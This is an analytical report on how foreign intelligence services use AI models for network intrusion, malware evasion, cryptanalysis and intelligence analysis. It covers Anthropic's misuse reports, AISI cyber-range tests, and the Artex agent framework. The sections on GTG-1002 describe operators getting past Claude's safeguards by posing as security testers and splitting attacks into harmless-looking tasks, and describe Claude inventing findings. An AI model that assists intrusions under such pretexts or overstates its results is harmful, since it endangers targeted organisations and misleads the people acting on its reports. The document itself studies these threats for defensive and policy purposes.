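In 2026, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, told a House subcommittee that the threat landscape was changing rapidly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the statement by the director, Lt. Gen. James Adams, listed AI among the key areas of weapons technology for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), along with biotechnology, quantum technology and advanced semiconductors. That remark concerns weapons development rather than the use of AI by the PLA's intelligence services.

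### Russia, as seen from Ukraine

Ukraine's agencies can say more than most about Russian military AI because they recover Russian equipment and malware. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets by itself. Inside the drone, the directorate found a Chinese minicomputer built around a module from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The drone depended on American technology, but anyone could buy the chip, and export controls on chatbots would not have affected the drone.

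The same year, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware that used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight language model, to write its commands. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, the hacking group that Western governments identify with the GRU's Unit 26165. Few public government statements tie a military intelligence service this closely to the use of AI.

### The Five Eyes warning

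The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On June 22, 2026, ten days after Lutnick's letter, the heads of their cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) both signed for the United States, so NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) has six signatures.

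The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They said AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks and shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. They also said adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively".

This warning is written very differently from ODNI's assessment. The agencies used no likelihood terms on their main claims, gave no confidence levels, and named neither a country nor a model. They were writing for company directors and wanted to frighten them into patching faster, taking old systems out of service, limiting who can log in to what, and rehearsing for a break-in. They admitted that none of this advice was new. The warning may well be right, but given its purpose, the agencies had little reason to dwell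 on their doubts.

It is also unclear what the agencies expected to happen within months. CyberScoop took them to mean that models with advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available to the public within the year, but the statement doesn't contain that forecast. The agencies may have meant the arrival of better models, or the effect of those models on real attacks, which could come much later than the models themselves.

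Euronews (2026) reported the warning alongside the restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was still in force. The agencies didn't mention the restriction or call for similar ones. They urged defenders to use AI. At the time, Lutnick's order classed four of the five governments and their companies as foreign.

By mid-September there was some early evidence to compare with the warning. Vulnerability reports had reached record levels, but nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. People usually report a flaw so that it can be fixed, while an intelligence service that finds one will normally keep it secret. The record numbers may therefore mean that defenders benefited more from the new models in the first few months than attackers did.

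Three months is a short test. The agencies also did not say how much they expected attacks to increase, so almost any result would fit what they wrote.

### Rivals' own AI and American AI

Nearly all of these statements are about AI that rivals build or run for themselves. ODNI's and the Pentagon's passages on China concern Chinese firms and talent. In 2026, ODNI came closest to discussing American models when it said that China is hurrying to reduce its dependence on the United States in semiconductors and AI, which implies that some dependence remains.

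Evidence that Chinese military researchers use American models comes from outside the intelligence agencies. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that they had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. The NSA, CISA and FBI have addressed the problem in an advisory on distillation.

People who argue for restrictions often cite both sorts of statement as if they supported the same conclusion, but in one respect they support opposite ones. As China's own models improve, the PLA becomes more dangerous but gains less from getting hold of an American model. A Pentagon finding that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap is therefore a good reason to worry about the PLA but a weaker reason to cut off foreign access to Fable 5, unless the remaining gap matters a great deal for intelligence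 work.

### China's account

Chinese officials describe the same models as a threat to China. On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main civilian intelligence service, published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a sign that AI was making it much more efficient to find vulnerabilities, develop malware, and turn both into weapons. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

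Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now quickly find many flaws, link them into a path of attack and carry out complex hacking tasks. He gave no example of an attack and, as Martin notes, did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. In that respect, his argument resembles the one American officials made about Fable 5 in June.

Chen listed political security first among six risks, warning that hostile forces could use generative AI to spread rumours cheaply and stir up confrontation. Hacking came second, and he did not mention China's own use of AI for it. He also objected to American technology controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. The article therefore serves China's case for open-weight models and against export controls, as well as its security.

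China routinely denies hacking other countries, although Western governments and security companies have attributed many operations to it. It issued another denial in December 2026, after The New York Times reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool to break into US government systems. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities", according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The spokesperson also accused others of spreading disinformation to smear China and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

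A blanket denial like this is weak evidence, since a government would issue one whether or not the accusation was true. But the accusation came from unnamed officials, and when the FBI issued an alert about the tool in November, it did not publicly connect the tool to the breaches or blame China for them.

President Trump played down the breach. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* reports that he told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and added that he thought the United States was better at it. His remark is not an intelligence assessment, but it makes Chen's concern easier to understand. If American agencies already spy on China more successfully than China spies on them, Chinese officials have reason to fear what those agencies could do with Mythos.

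## How could AI help a foreign service break into networks and read encrypted messages?

An AI model can now do most of the technical work of breaking into a computer network, while people pick the target and decide how far to go. Foreign spies have used models this way since at least 2025, though only one of the main public cases, a piece of Russian malware, points to a military intelligence service. Encryption has held up better than network defences. AI has found new weaknesses in some ciphers, but the easier way to read someone's encrypted messages is usually to break into the phone or computer that displays them.

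### What a model does at each stage

An intrusion usually has five stages. The hackers study the target from outside, look for a flaw, get in, spread from the first machine to others, and copy the data they want.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail how AI was used in all five. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese and state-sponsored. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them.

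The operators ran copies of Claude as a team of agents, which act on a computer and react to the results without waiting for a person at each step. One agent split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless and assigned them to the others. To get round Claude's training against such work, the operators claimed to be security firm employees testing defences.

Reconnaissance is mostly cataloguing, and the operators left nearly all of it to Claude once they had entered a target. Claude listed hundreds of services and worked on several organisations at once. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems thinks this changes whom hackers target. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, but computing time is now cheap enough for agents to search anyone's old software and forgotten web pages, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and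 friends* (2026). If that is right, a foreign service could examine every small supplier to a defence ministry.

The next job is to find a flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. In one example from the 2025 campaign, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack.

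AI agents have had more trouble breaking into networks than scouting them. The security company Deepwatch describes an attacker known as knaithe, whose agents ran on a DeepSeek model. The agents mapped the targets well enough but got stuck at the login barriers, so knaithe used what they had found to break in manually. Many intruders avoid this problem by starting with a stolen password or tricking an employee with a fake email.

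GTG-1002's AI agents spread through networks by collecting passwords and certificates, trying them on other systems and recording which ones worked where. People reviewed what the agents had collected and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a suspected Chinese group worked in much the same way inside another victim's network, using Claude Code through third-party relay services. TrendAI, the security firm that found this case, had only low confidence about which group it was.

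GTG-1002 gave Claude the most freedom at the last stage. Over two to six hours, Claude searched databases, copied records and sorted them by intelligence value. A person then spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to take. Claude also kept notes that let one operator continue another's work. Anthropic found signs that the group passed lasting access to other teams, which would be normal in a large intelligence service.

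Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company based this on the volume and pace of requests but doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage. In the two examples with timings, people accounted for at most a seventh of the hours. People still made the riskiest decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to attack.

They also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. In late 2025, Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved since, but an invented finding would still be a particular problem for a spy agency, because other people act on the information it provides.

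### How researchers measure hacking ability

One of the two main kinds of test the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to exploit a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. On easier challenges, it scored above 85 percent, and several other models scored above or close to 85 percent too, according to UC Today.

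Isolated puzzles are a poor test of whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished this range in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AppSec Adventures' summary of AISI's findings. AISI reports that a later version finished the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The later version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it finished in three of ten attempts.

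Ten attempts is a small sample, and luck could explain part of the difference between three successes and six. Even a success rate of three in ten would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, five of them would produce at least one success about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, and the ranges don't test whether anyone would. They have no defenders watching the network and no defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The networks are also small, and the model starts with a foothold inside. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

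The missing penalty for noise is a serious omission when the attacker is an intelligence service. A spy often wants to stay inside a ministry's network undetected for years, while a criminal who steals a customer database in an afternoon may not care if the victim finds out the next day.

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest American models. One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in developing exploits. Its hardest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine.

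| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a simulated network attack | 17 | 28.5 |

The ExploitBench numbers come from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, and the last row comes from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, reached step 11 on average in the simulated attack. CAISI had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time of its release.

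Kimi K3 was less capable than its American rivals but more compliant. It helped with exploits and attacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two institutes concluded that, if directed to and given initial access, it could on its own attack small, weakly defended company networks, which many real organisations have.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already outpacing these tests by July, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Once the best models complete a range, it can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Range scores also measure a model working alone, and an experienced team using the same model should do better.

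### A Russian group that rebuilt its malware automatically

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most extensive espionage case involves a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The company says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments link to the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service. So this is not a case of hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, using Claude.

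Even so, the group's interests were largely military. It planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including defence and intelligence bodies, embassies and arms companies. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development software for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

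GTG-20006 used AI throughout its operations, probably most importantly to keep its malware hidden. In the past, when security products began to recognise a malicious program, its developers had to spend time rewriting it. This group had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools. When a tool was detected, other agents changed and rebuilt it until the detections stopped, then prepared it for use. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

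Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can write them. The qualification is sensible because defenders can also watch what a program does while it runs, such as copying a whole mailbox at night, and that behavior is harder to disguise by rewriting the code.

Most of the group's operations used methods that an investigator would have recognised ten years ago. It sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving away access, and it compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. AI let the group run many such efforts at once. The group also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In North Africa, it took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority.

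### A Chinese-speaking group that searched for new flaws

The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 put more of its effort into zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Intelligence services value them highly because no patch exists. Finding them has traditionally taken rare skill and a lot of time.

The group set up agents to take apart the software inside network equipment, form theories about where it might be weak, write exploits and test them on copies in its own lab. The agents ran around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A model can easily report a flaw that turns out to be harmless, but Anthropic also says that the group's lab tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and that the group produced working exploits for several families of network and security equipment.

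It's less clear whom the group worked for. Anthropic calls the group's activity a sustained espionage operation and places the operators in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) at one point describes the whole operation as the work of two undergraduates, which simplifies Anthropic's findings.

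The targets are also confusing. The group went after roughly 50 organisations, scanned foreign government networks and ran 13 agents that collected public material, including from US military websites, on subjects that matched Chinese state priorities. Yet Anthropic says the operators focused their hands-on intrusions exclusively on victims inside China. This seems inconsistent with its report that they retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

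The operators could be contractors for a state agency, students building up a portfolio, or both. Anthropic names no sponsor.

### Which Claude models the hackers used

In all the hacking cases in its September report, Anthropic found that the hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which it credits to those two models' safeguards. The cases therefore show what spies could do with models that Commerce Secretary Lutnick took no action on in June.

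This finding has limits. Fable 5 was open to the public for only three days in June and then from July 1, so the report covers about two months of ordinary use. Mythos went only to selected organisations. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and a careful intelligence officer with a convincing cover story would be hard to tell apart from a security researcher.

### LAMEHUG and the GRU

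The strongest public link between a military intelligence service and AI hacking is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team connected, with moderate confidence, to the GRU's Unit 26165. LAMEHUG carried requests in ordinary language instead of the built-in commands that most malware carries. It sent the requests over the internet to a hosted copy of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran the commands that came back. Those commands gathered information about the infected computer and collected documents from it.

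A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so Qwen added little to what the malware could do. It may have made LAMEHUG harder to recognise, because the commands weren't in the file for a security product to find. The operation looks like an experiment that would be easy to repeat. If the company hosting Qwen had blocked the requests, the hackers could have run a copy on their own server.

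Google also observed Russian military hackers using AI to generate scripts for malware, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025).

### Artex

Artex is an open-source program that runs teams of AI agents to test a network's security by attacking it. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026, and hackers were using it for real attacks by August. It doesn't include a model, so users have to connect it to one. It works with Claude, GPT and Chinese models including DeepSeek and Kimi.

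The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of Artex and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models dominant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The bureau attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test. So the attackers mostly chose cheap, adequate models over the strongest ones available.

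Some attackers have used American models. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used Artex with Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed personal data on about 67,000 people. The article doesn't link the attacker to any government.

In October, Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-aligned group it calls Storm-0940 had used Artex against hundreds of organisations. The group got into cloud applications belonging to ConnectWise, an American company that provides software to IT firms, and used them to try to reach the company's customers. Microsoft said that some of the group's attacks went from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours, though most of the targeting failed.

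Artex may have contributed little to that success. The group's automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The group got into customers' systems with credentials stolen from ConnectWise, and nobody has established how it stole them. Huntress, a security company that investigated separately, saw the attacker move through customers in sorted order a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list", something that can be done without AI.

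CISA, one of the US agencies behind the Five Eyes warning, took a similar view of these tools in general in a November 30 alert. It said the tools don't change the techniques hackers use or the flaws they exploit, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The tools let hackers attack more organisations, faster and by more routes. They are also noisy for now, so defenders have a chance to spot them, though very little time to react, Help Net Security notes.

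On December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably used the AI tool Artex to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* summarises the story. The CIA system was an unclassified system for analysing public information, which other US spy agencies also use, and the FBI system was the National Crime Information Center. US officials told the newspaper they had become "more confident" that China-affiliated hackers were responsible.

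Accounts differ on how much of this involved Artex. Gulf News connects the tool only to the FBI and Agriculture intrusions and treats the CIA breach separately. A US official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach exposed no classified information.

The FBI's November 13 alert attributed attacks with Artex to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". It did not connect the tool to these breaches or blame China for them. But it listed the ConnectWise attack, according to iAfrica, and Microsoft had already linked that attack to a China-aligned group. CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies involving this kind of tool, but did not name the victims or a country. By the evening of December 4, no agency involved had confirmed who was responsible.

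The published accounts also don't identify which model Artex used in these breaches or which Chinese service the hackers worked for. If the hackers used DeepSeek, restrictions on American models such as Claude would have made no difference. The breaches would also be evidence about a civilian service rather than a military one if the hackers worked for the Ministry of State Security.

### Doubts about the company reports

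Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security products. In its 2025 report, Anthropic called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining why, as The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out. Anthropic also left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malicious files, that would let other investigators look for the same hackers, so readers have to take the attribution on trust.

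Another difficulty, which The Record raised, is that Anthropic and scientists at Carnegie Mellon had found earlier in 2025 that almost no popular language model could attack a network of several machines on its own. Yet within months, Anthropic reported a campaign in which Claude did nearly everything.

The software around the model may explain the change. Anthropic later wrote that GTG-1002 used about as many techniques as medium-risk hackers, and stood out for using an agent to direct the attack. The 2025 report likewise says the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. If the software does explain the change, the campaign was less of a technical leap than the report's summary suggests.

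Vineeta Sangaraju of the security company Black Duck asked why Anthropic's safeguards had worked so badly, and whether the company limited how much a model could do on its own during suspicious activity. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, improved its classifiers and begun work on earlier detection. It argued that defenders need the same abilities that the attackers had misused.

That argument also helps Anthropic sell Claude to security teams, as do its reports of how well Claude hacks. This self-interest doesn't prove that the company is exaggerating, and the reports include details that don't help sales, such as the findings Claude invented and the simple lie that got past its safeguards.

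The September 2026 report is easier to check because it includes technical traces and names individual pieces of malware. Microsoft had also published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi operation in July, before Anthropic described it. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the Russian operation happened, but only Anthropic has the records needed to confirm how much of the work Claude did.

Several organisations have studied the AI tool Artex, and their numbers don't always agree. CrowdStrike, a security company, said a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda had used it against more than 200 organisations. iAfrica says at least nine were compromised, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days.

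Something similar happened with ConnectWise. Some news reports on the FBI alert say the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins, which matches Microsoft's account. Huntress at one point counted more than 300 successful attempts.

Each AI company also has records only of its own models, and nobody outside China can watch what a Chinese service does with a model on its own computers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers couldn't determine which model the agents used in one AI-driven campaign against organisations in Taiwan. The public record probably overstates the share of state hacking that involves Claude, because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds.

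### Getting round encryption

Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic signals. A service can collect enormous amounts of internet traffic, but encryption makes most of it unreadable without a secret key.

A hacker can read encrypted messages without breaking the encryption by getting access to them where their owner reads them. GTG-20006 did this with WhatsApp by linking its own devices to victims' accounts. It turned off read receipts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

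That method takes a separate effort for each victim, and the victim may notice. Breaking the cipher would let a service read the messages of everyone who used it, including old ones it had intercepted and stored, without touching anyone's device. A service that broke digital signatures, which show who issued a file, could pass off malware as a genuine software update. These are good reasons for the PLA's Cyberspace Force to have research units working on encryption, as Costello believes it does.

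### What AI has and hasn't broken

RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. Longer numbers are harder to factor. In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number, setting a public record, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics chips, without needing a new mathematical method.

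Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes two more problems with keys of that length, one of which concerns factoring many keys at once. A major intelligence service could surely afford the computing power, so anything that 1,024-bit keys still protect is at risk.

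Most current systems use keys of at least 2,048 bits. By the usual estimates, a 1,024-bit key has about 80 bits of strength and a 2,048-bit key about 112, so breaking the longer key takes roughly 2³², or four billion, times as much work. The published AI results don't come close to closing that gap.

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length, but nobody is known to have built one. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum encryption, much of which relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice-based encryption is secure because certain problems about distances in such a grid are hard to solve.

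On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an unreleased Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth describes an attack on certain structured lattices that would run on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

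The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues them, said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

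According to The Straits Times, the NSA warned on December 2 that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, but the agency did not say what the discoveries were. In a joint statement with other US officials, it said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

Britain's cyber security agency said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice papers and involved encryption now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). NIST's reassurance about the lattice results therefore doesn't settle the NSA's concern. Outsiders can't judge how serious the unpublished discoveries are, or whether a foreign service could reproduce them with the models it has.

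US officials urged organisations to switch to post-quantum encryption faster, but the switch protects only messages sent afterwards. A foreign service can keep the messages it has already intercepted and wait for a way to break the old encryption.

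## How could AI help a military analyse intelligence and choose targets?

AI models can translate, sort and summarise far more material than a military's analysts could read, and the newest can often work out roughly where someone took a photo. People with apparent ties to the Chinese and Iranian states have used Claude for this kind of work. None of the cases Anthropic has published shows a foreign military striking a target with a model's help.

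### What a model adds at each step

Intelligence services usually describe their work as a cycle of five steps: deciding what they need to know (tasking), gathering material (collection), putting it into usable form (processing), working out what it means (analysis), and sending the result to whoever needs it (dissemination).

Some Chinese engineers hope to use a language model in this cycle. In October 2024, the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state-owned arms maker NORINCO, applied to patent a military model based on ChatGLM, a family of Chinese open-weight models. The inventors planned to train it on spies' reports, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, technical data on weapons, and open-source intelligence, which is material that anyone can obtain. They claimed it could help at every step, but a patent application doesn't show that the model works.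 *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, summarises the application and many other Chinese military documents.

In tasking, an analyst turns a commander's broad question into a list of things to look for. To find out whether a brigade is about to move, the analyst might ask for signs of fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and new radio traffic. A model can draft such a list in seconds. It can also explain a technology to an analyst who has just started covering it, a use that researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences proposed in 2023.

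Militaries collect intelligence through interception and hacking, but a lot of useful material is public. Anthropic found that an Iran-linked user, whom it calls GTG-30005, had Claude help build a program to gather public data on US naval forces in the region. The user compiled targeting handbooks that contained names of US personnel taken from photo captions, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and scripts for finding commercial satellite images. The same account developed software for Iranian state systems, but Anthropic does not name an agency behind the handbooks or report any attack that used them.

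Language models probably save the most labour in processing intelligence, because this includes transcribing, translating and labelling. Images also need processing, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied to patent an agent that takes a request in ordinary language, picks out the right satellite data and prepares it for analysis. Its inventors relied on Meta's Llama models. Another PLA institute proposed using a model to turn internet news into tables of political and economic events, and discussed training it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

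Analysis often means combining weak clues. A radio message about fuel, a satellite photo of tanker trucks and a soldier's complaint on social media about a holiday mean little separately, but together they might show that a unit is leaving. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Chinese companies used AI to track US forces by combining flight-tracking data, shipping logs and satellite images, according to The Free Press Journal, citing The Washington Post. China's policy of military-civil fusion gives the PLA ways to benefit from these companies' work, although they are not an intelligence service.

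The last step, dissemination, involves a lot of writing. Anthropic describes a China-based operation, GTG-14020, in which one person used Claude in place of a team of analysts. Claude turned sources in several languages into Chinese-language files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders and others. The files followed templates with a space for anything that could give the state leverage over the person. The readers would probably be China's religious affairs bodies, which are civilian, but a military service could use the same method for files on foreign officers.

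The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying states are "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus". He thought AI was making surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments watch.

### Sorting a million messages

A made-up example shows why sorting matters so much. Suppose a service intercepts 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of them relevant, and uses a model that catches 95 percent of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

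| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flagged messages, or 4.5 percent, are relevant. The model classifies about 98 percent of messages correctly, but relevant messages are so rare that even a small error rate on the others produces far more false alarms than correct flags. A flagged message is still about 45 times as likely to be relevant as one picked at random, since only one message in a thousand is relevant.

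The model also cuts the amount of reading about 48-fold. If a linguist can read 500 messages a day, reading all one million would take 2,000 working days. Reading only the messages the model flags would take 42 working days, or about a week for a team of eight.

Most of the remaining work comes from false alarms. If the engineers halved the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the linguists would have only 10,940 messages to read. If they instead raised the share of relevant messages caught from 95 to 99 percent, the linguists would have 40 more messages to read, all of them relevant.

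The service could also run a second, more careful model on the flagged messages. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would leave about 1,300 messages, of which 69 percent would be relevant. The two models together would miss about 98 relevant messages, compared with 50 for the first model alone. In practice, both would probably make mistakes on the same slang and bad recordings, so the second model would help less than this calculation suggests.

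The 50 messages that the first model misses may also be unusually important, because people who use code words or an obscure dialect are harder for a model to understand and may have more to hide. If a service stopped reading unflagged messages, careful targets would have an easy way to avoid attention.

An intelligence service short of linguists has a lot to gain from AI translation. A model can roughly translate everything, so the linguists can focus on the messages that look important instead of guessing which conversations are worth translating and leaving the rest unread. PLA researchers have complained of a shortage of language skills, although they were writing about propaganda.

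Models can also do the work of linguists in live conversations. Anthropic reports that a China-based user who did not speak Arabic ran a covert recruitment effort in Syria in the local dialect, while Claude translated the replies as they arrived. The operation targeted Uyghurs. Claude refused some of the worst requests, including one for covert interrogation.

### When the information is wrong

In 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. They called off the operation when officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the material on board. The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* attributes this account to a CNN report based on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence was "entirely false" but "almost started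 a war". Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says the incident happened during the war with Iran.

If CNN's account is right, several people must have acted on the report before anyone checked the chatbot's claim. Keeping a human in charge would not easily fix this problem, because it is hard for a commander to tell which sentences in a finished report came from a model.

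Chinese military researchers have worried for years about the unreliability of language models. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described an open-source intelligence model they had built from Llama. They argued that it could give commanders accurate support, but wrote that current language models invented too much to be used directly in such work. According to Haver, other researchers at the academy warned that the limits of systems like ChatGPT could have catastrophic consequences in command and control.

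Some of those complaints may be out of date, because they were about models that now look primitive. But the chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo was in use in 2026.

Better models may not solve the separate problem of planted information. The academy's researchers feared that rivals would use AI to make fake technical documents and deepfakes for Chinese analysts to find. Suppose a rival slips 1,000 convincing fakes into the million messages in place of irrelevant ones, and the model flags them as often as it flags real ones. The pile of flagged messages would grow by only about 900, too few for anyone to notice. But the linguists reading it would find 950 fakes that looked as useful as the 950 real messages.

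Haver thinks Western agencies should prepare for Chinese counterintelligence to do the same to them. She also points to a weakness more particular to China, where developers have to keep their models in line with Communist Party ideology. A model trained on slanted analysis will produce more of it, and she worries that this could reinforce a reported habit of assuming the worst about foreigners and lead to overreaction. Some Chinese security researchers fear instead that an American model such as ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

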